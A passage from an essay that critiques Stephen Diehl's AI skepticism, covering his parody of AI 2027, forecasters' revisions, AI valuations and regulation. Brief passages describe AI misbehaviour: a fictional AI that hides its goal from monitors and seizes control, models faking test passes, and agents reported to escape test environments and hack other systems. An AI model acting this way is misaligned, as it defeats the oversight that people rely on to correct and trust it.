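Diehl did engage with a version of this worry in May 2025, in a satire called *AI Slopocalypse 2027*. It rewrites *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) almost paragraph by paragraph. *AI 2027*, published a month earlier and co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up AI research until AI surpasses people at everything. Diehl renames the company "OpenSlop" and replaces intelligence with slop.

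| | *AI 2027* | Diehl's parody |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the forecast | Trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, work experience at OpenAI | Science fiction, "trend exaggerations", video games, vibes, and an ideology that "coincidentally, pays our bills" |
| Early 2026 | AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster | AI helps OpenSlop make slop 50% faster |
| Late 2026 | "AI Takes Some Jobs", and 10,000 people protest in Washington | "AI Takes Some Brain Cells", and a new viral dance distracts everyone from the protest |

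The first pair repeats the kayfabe charge that the forecasters live off the story they tell. The second mocks their precision by showing that the 50% sounds just as authoritative when it measures something ridiculous. The third introduces Diehl's alternative worry, which seems to be that AI is more likely to make people stupid and passive than to kill them. This gradually becomes the parody's main subject. By 2028 the AI safety community has given up, because the disasters it predicted "manifestly failed to occur". In 2030 an AI releases a calming agent derived from cat purrs, and nearly everyone ends up immobile and blissful, with implants feeding slop directly into their brains.

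The parody includes most of what safety researchers worry about. Its AI learns in training to maximize engagement, hides this from the systems that monitor it, builds a successor with the same goal and takes control of the world. Diehl ridicules the goal but doesn't explain why the rest couldn't happen. The parody is only a joke, but the market essay doesn't explain this either.

*AI 2027* is also a strange target for someone who complains about vagueness. Kokotajlo and colleagues found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague", and they put dates and numbers on theirs so that people could later check who was right. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%.

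They have changed their forecasts as evidence came in. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automating a company's software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These terms are clumsy but defined,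 which solves Diehl's problem with "AGI".

The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%.

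These estimates could easily be wrong. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and some of the forecasters' other methods rely on what AI companies report about their own productivity. The forecasters couldn't firmly explain why their earlier model had been so wrong. But they published the failure and changed their numbers because of it, so Diehl's fourth step, in which failures disappear into the story, doesn't describe them well.

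### Whether warnings are a form of hype

The AI Now Institute makes a more careful version of Diehl's claim about the villains, one that doesn't require anyone to be insincere. It argues that promises of AGI and warnings about existential risk both make AI look immensely powerful. The warnings draw attention to the systems they describe and feed the idea of an arms race with China, which has encouraged export controls. They also reduce the policy debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower.

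The institute is right that grand claims are useful to companies. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change anyway, so AGI is the best hope and the data centers should go ahead. Calling a product dangerous is also useful to a company because it signals to investors that the product works.

But many of the people giving the warnings want measures that would badly hurt AI companies. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a report that calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that superintelligence takes perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. Diehl could reply that fear attracts investors whether or not anyone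 agrees to a pause. That may be true, but then the warnings help the industry by accident, and the people giving them aren't performing.

A motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A roofer stands to gain from telling you that your roof leaks, but the sensible way to find out whether it does is to look at the roof.

Diehl's kayfabe theory, which treats AGI talk as a performance, makes it easy to avoid checking whether claims about AI are true. Under the theory, a confident founder is playing the hero, a worried researcher is playing the villain, and a failure becomes part of the story. Diehl says that even critics benefit, and that presumably applies to Diehl too. Because the theory can accommodate any statement about AI, it is hard to refute but no help in deciding which statements to believe.

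The comparison with wrestling can be tested, though. Wrestlers stop performing backstage, so if AGI talk is a performance, people in the industry should be less impressed by AI in private than in public.

The little evidence available points the other way. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for Axios, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast, and that many employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Such a leak could still work as a boast about secret technology, but it would be an expensive one because the company can't sell a model that is too dangerous to release.

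Sincere people can be wrong, so the risks need separate evidence. Diehl provides a little of it in his complaint that models asked to fix a failing software test would often just fake a pass. Some of the strongest models were still cheating on METR's tests in 2026.

This is a small example of what safety researchers worry about, an AI that learns to score well instead of doing what people want. It is far less serious than human extinction and doesn't show that extinction is likely. Diehl's engagement-obsessed SlopAgent is a comic version of the same problem.

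## The AI boom as a bubble, and what Diehl would have the law do

Diehl objects to AGI talk partly on financial grounds. In *What is AI actually worth?*, Diehl argues that such talk leads managers to overpay for AI products and investors to overpay for AI companies.

### Who is paying

In Diehl's account, managers dream of running a company without paying for labor, and consultants sell them plans for doing this, mainly to win more work. The company now needs an "AI strategy", so it builds an internal chatbot or a tool that searches its own documents. The project has little to do with the company's business, but it lets executives show the board that they're doing something. Diehl says about 95% of these projects fail.

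Diehl credits that figure only to "some recent studies". It appears to come from an August 2025 MIT report. The economist Servaas Storm writes in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that the report found only 5% of companies were getting a return on generative AI. But Diehl's blog index dates the essay June 17, 2025, before the report came out. Diehl may have revised the text later (the title on the page differs slightly from the one in the index) or may have had other studies in mind.

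But a company that has had no return yet hasn't necessarily failed. Storm also cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which about one company in 18 had integrated AI deeply and credited it with more than 5% of earnings. That share is close to the MIT figure, but a company could fall short of McKinsey's much higher standard and still be benefiting from AI. Nearly two-thirds of the companies hadn't begun to expand AI across the business, so it was too early to judge the results.

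Demand has changed a lot since then. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, AI revenue lagged behind spending until late 2025, when coding agents arrived and corporate demand grew so fast that Anthropic struggled to provide enough server capacity. By about the second quarter of 2026, some companies with bills in the millions were asking whether the agents were worth the money. Their doubts about value are real, but bills that large suggest heavy use, which a chatbot that exists to impress the board wouldn't get.

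In Diehl's account, venture capital firms had billions in idle money after crypto and the metaverse disappointed them, and they put it into AI labs because a professional investor can't justify sitting on cash. The labs' spending generated excitement, which attracted SoftBank and the sovereign wealth funds of the Gulf states. They bought in at higher valuations, which made the first investors' bets look clever. Diehl thinks the aim is to sell to somebody richer and more foolish before the boom ends.

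Anthropic's shares give this some support. Evans (2026) reports that the company raised \$65 billion in a private round that valued it at \$965 billion. When it went public on November 19, it was worth \$2.01 trillion at the opening price and about \$1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By early December it was worth \$1.4 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects \$45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). People who bought at the first day's close had lost about 20% in two weeks, while investors from the private round were still well ahead. But a two-week fall doesn't show that the early investors were selling something worthless.

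Diehl's chain also leaves out the biggest spenders. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship there, covers the five largest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Their capital spending was about \$380 billion in 2025, and Hepp expects it to roughly double in 2026. Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital spending with cash from their businesses. These companies aren't desperate either. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked Zitron's 2024 claim that Meta was dying and that Google no longer knew how to grow. In the first half of 2026, the operating profit of Google's parent, Alphabet, rose 30% from a year earlier, to \$80 billion.

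The five companies now borrow much more than they did. They issued about \$28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, about \$120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026. Storm adds that many of the deals are circular. Nvidia, for example, invests in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips.

Some of the debt is also hard to see. Hepp describes a deal from June 2026 in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a separate company to borrow \$35 billion for Anthropic's computing. It works like this:

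1. The new company buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt stays off Anthropic's books.
2. Anthropic's lease payments pay the lenders.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips.
4. If the sale doesn't cover the debt, the chips' manufacturer, Broadcom, has promised to make up the difference.

But Broadcom's business depends on AI chips too. A slump bad enough to stop Anthropic's payments would probably flood the market with used chips and hurt Broadcom just when the lenders needed it.

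### Tens of billions or trillions

Diehl accepts that AI is a lasting industry, but says its "true market capitalization" is in the tens of billions of dollars, not trillions. Market capitalization is the total value of a company's shares, so it isn't comparable with annual sales, which are also different from profit.

Sales are already above Diehl's range. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at \$100 billion by July 2026. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a year; Anthropic, for instance, multiplies its last 28 days by 13. Evans warns that Anthropic counts revenue before paying its computing partners and OpenAI counts it afterwards, so the combined figure is a bit rough.

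OpenAI's share also caused some confusion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says the company reported about \$50 billion in October, \$20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. *OpenAI Faces \$20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes this to a difference in method rather than a collapse in sales. Todd's date may therefore be early, but not by much, because the two companies' actual revenue from July to September was \$27 billion, or \$108 billion at a yearly rate.

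The profits are much less impressive. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures from its stock market filing, and Dina gives OpenAI's from press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | \$17 billion | \$10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | \$567 million | about \$13.5 billion |
| Value, early December 2026 | \$1.4 trillion on the stock market | \$1.25 trillion sought in an unfinished funding round |

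A simple model connects profit to value. If a business will make a profit of $E$ next year, its profit grows at a rate $g$ forever, and investors want a return of $r$, it is worth

$$V = \frac{E}{r-g}.$$

With $r = 9\%$ and $g = 5\%$, that's 25 times next year's profit. Even \$90 billion, near the top of Diehl's range, would imply a profit of only \$3.6 billion a year for the whole industry. Anthropic's third-quarter loss included \$2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without them, it would have made about \$1.4 billion in operating profit in one quarter, before tax. Diehl's figure is almost certainly too low, even without counting Nvidia, which was worth \$3.6 trillion in November.

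But the actual prices are hard to justify under the same model. To be worth \$1.4 trillion, Anthropic would need to earn \$56 billion a year, or 82% of its revenue at the third quarter's pace. No company with its computing bills will keep that much as profit, so shareholders are relying on years of fast growth. They may get it, but Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

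Anthropic at least has \$131 billion on hand, and it took in \$3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most of its \$23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter is an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into its shares rose in value. The bigger danger is its \$895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

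OpenAI is the better example of what Diehl had in mind. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to \$45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the \$45 billion is roughly 80% above the company's earlier forecast, and that OpenAI expects to burn another \$40 billion in 2027. OpenAI also expects its revenue to triple next year to about \$105 billion. That looks ambitious, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About \$50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue has not grown for two months.

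The AI business is much larger than Diehl allowed for. There may well still be a bubble around it, since even investors who are right about a technology can lose everything by paying too much for it.

### The case for a crash

In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, Diehl goes further and hopes for a crash. His precedent is the dot-com crash of 2000, which the internet survived even though companies without business models failed. Their fiber-optic lines and data centers went up for sale at low prices. Diehl says this let the lasting internet giants emerge.

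Diehl expects the same from AI. The server farms, open-source models, software and research papers would still be there. With cheap computing, small teams could compete by solving a specific problem for a specific customer instead of chasing AGI. Diehl saw an early sign of this in Chinese firms that were building good models for far less money than American firms.

Hepp partly agrees about the precedent. The fiber networks of the late 1990s became indispensable, although much of the financing behind their first owners failed. But fiber lasts for decades, much longer than AI chips. Storm puts the useful life of data center equipment at three to five years and its depreciation at 20–30% a year. At 25%, a chip keeps about 42% of its value after three years and 24% after five. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but anyone hoping to build a company on secondhand chips would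 have only a few years to use them.

Storm also objects that AI data centers are hard to use for anything else. This matters less for Diehl's argument, because the small firms he has in mind would use them for AI.

A crash may not be necessary, either. If prices keep falling, small firms can have most of what Diehl wants for them without a recession. By Storm's comparison of 2025 prices, a news site that processes 500 million tokens (pieces of text) a month would pay \$70 with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and \$3,750 with OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 a Chinese lab released a free model that came close to the leading American systems. Computing may be getting cheaper too. In early December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, although Anthropic was still paying a premium for computing at short notice in the third quarter.

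The stronger objection comes from Diehl's own backlash essay, in which Diehl warns that pension funds have a lot riding on AI and that a fall could spread through the wider stock market. In the July essay, Diehl describes a crash as painful for "the speculators" and a "liberation for the builders", but many of the people who would lose money are future pensioners who never chose to bet on AI.

In Hepp's stress test for Chicago Booth, a severe fall would take roughly \$10–14 trillion off the value of AI-linked shares. Lenders would lose much less, about \$60–140 billion, because a data center with a solvent tenant can keep paying its debts while share prices fall. Hepp doesn't expect a repeat of 2008, because the first losses would mostly miss the banks and fall on private lending funds, and so largely on the pension plans and university endowments that invest in them. Hepp presents the share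 figure as an illustration, not a forecast, but it makes Diehl's cheerful account of a crash hard to accept.

The economist Dean Baker addresses this harm more directly in *Bursting The AI Bubble Just Might Be Better For (Almost) Everyone*. Baker thinks a crash would make room in the economy for more useful spending, but admits that Congress might not provide enough of it. Unemployment could then stay high for a long time, as it did after the crashes of 2000 and 2007. Baker calls this a political obstacle rather than an economic one.

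Baker's follow-up, *The AI Bubble and Counterfeit Money* (2025), makes probably the best argument for wanting a crash: if this is a bubble, "the sooner it bursts, the better", because it will burst eventually and the debts are growing in the meantime. Diehl could have used this argument, which doesn't depend on cheap chips or a golden age of small firms. It does depend on there being a bubble, and Baker admits there may not be one.

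### An objection from the left

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer think this kind of criticism misses the point. Calling something hype means saying it doesn't work as advertised. That's useful to an investor, they argue, but nobody else learns from it whom the technology serves or what those people use it for.

Wages are their clearest example. Diehl calls the managers' dream of replacing their workers a fiction. Blix and Glimmer reply that an employer can benefit without replacing anyone, because even a mediocre substitute, if it is cheap, leaves workers with less power to ask for higher wages. Workers can therefore hear a threat in the same sales pitch that advertises AI to investors. Blix and Glimmer compare AI to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of the market by being cheap enough rather than better.

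They make a similar point about surveillance. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media posts and cancel visas. The system will flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to frighten people out of speaking, those errors help. A more accurate system wouldn't solve the problem.

This is a good objection to the July essay, where the people Diehl wants to free are mostly software engineers. It's less fair to Diehl's work as a whole, because the backlash essay covers job losses, disinformation and the concentration of power, and says that some uses are real whether or not we approve of them. Blix and Glimmer are also too quick to leave worrying about bad investments to venture capitalists. If Hepp is right about where the losses would fall, workers would bear some of them through their pensions.

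### Diehl's policy options

Near the end of the backlash essay, Diehl complains that AI's critics are loud about its dangers and vague about what the law should do. Diehl then goes through some possibilities:

- **Bans on certain kinds of neural network.** Diehl thinks these would be impractical and would probably violate the First Amendment, because algorithms are "just math".
- **Copyright penalties.** The law could impose large fines on companies that deploy AI trained on copyrighted work without consent or a license. Diehl considers this far easier to do legally.
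- **Disclosure.** Companies that train large commercial models might have to publish what data they used and submit to audits.
- **Liability.** The law could settle who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm.
- **Automation taxes.** Companies would pay when automation demonstrably displaces workers, and the money would go to retraining or the social safety net.

Diehl raises the last three as questions for debate without endorsing any of them. Disclosure looks like the natural place to start, since authors can't easily demand payment for their work if they don't know that a company used it. The automation tax would be the hardest to run, because nobody can identify the people an employer displaces by not hiring anyone new.

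The argument against bans is weaker than Diehl makes it sound. A government could limit very large training runs, which need warehouses full of chips, without banning the underlying mathematics. In 2021 Diehl called for a blanket ban on crypto, though a blockchain is just as much an algorithm as an AI model is. Earlier in the backlash essay, Diehl says that AI's harms might justify "pauses in deployment", but doesn't include a pause among the options.

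The strangest omission from these options is financial regulation. Diehl wanted crypto tokens regulated as securities to protect the public from bad investments. Diehl also thinks AI is a bubble that threatens pensions, yet none of these options would do anything about it. Hepp's suggestions address the problem more directly. Hepp suggests that pension funds press for the names of the companies whose payments they ultimately depend on, and that boards test how their portfolios would fare if several of those companies failed together.

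### Whether regulation is only a show

In the kayfabe essay, Diehl treats regulation as part of the show. That no longer describes European law well. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

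The fines may not deter anyone. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of \$35 billion would be about \$1 billion, which the company burns through in eight or nine days. Losing access to the European market would hurt a lot more, but the Commission still has to show that it will use its power to shut companies out.

Diehl's description fits the United States better. In October 2026 Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state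 laws wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

A company drafting the rules for its own industry is an example of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines this as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. Diehl doesn't seem to have written a post about AI lobbying, which is surprising after the 2022 campaign against the crypto lobby.

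Capture explains the American record better than theater does, because companies wouldn't pay so much to influence rules that didn't matter. Hillier (2026) reports in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that eight of the largest tech firms spent \$71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and that AI money now funds both sides of the fight over regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a \$100 million political fund to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties.

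The model for this was crypto's election fund, Fairshake, which Hillier says has raised \$193 million for the 2026 midterms. In *Thoughts tagged "AI lobby"*, Molly White, who signed the 2022 letter with Diehl, quotes Senator Elissa Slotkin as saying that, as with crypto, the money had left many senators "scared to stick their neck out" on AI. White notes that Slotkin received \$10 million in support from crypto's political funds in 2024.
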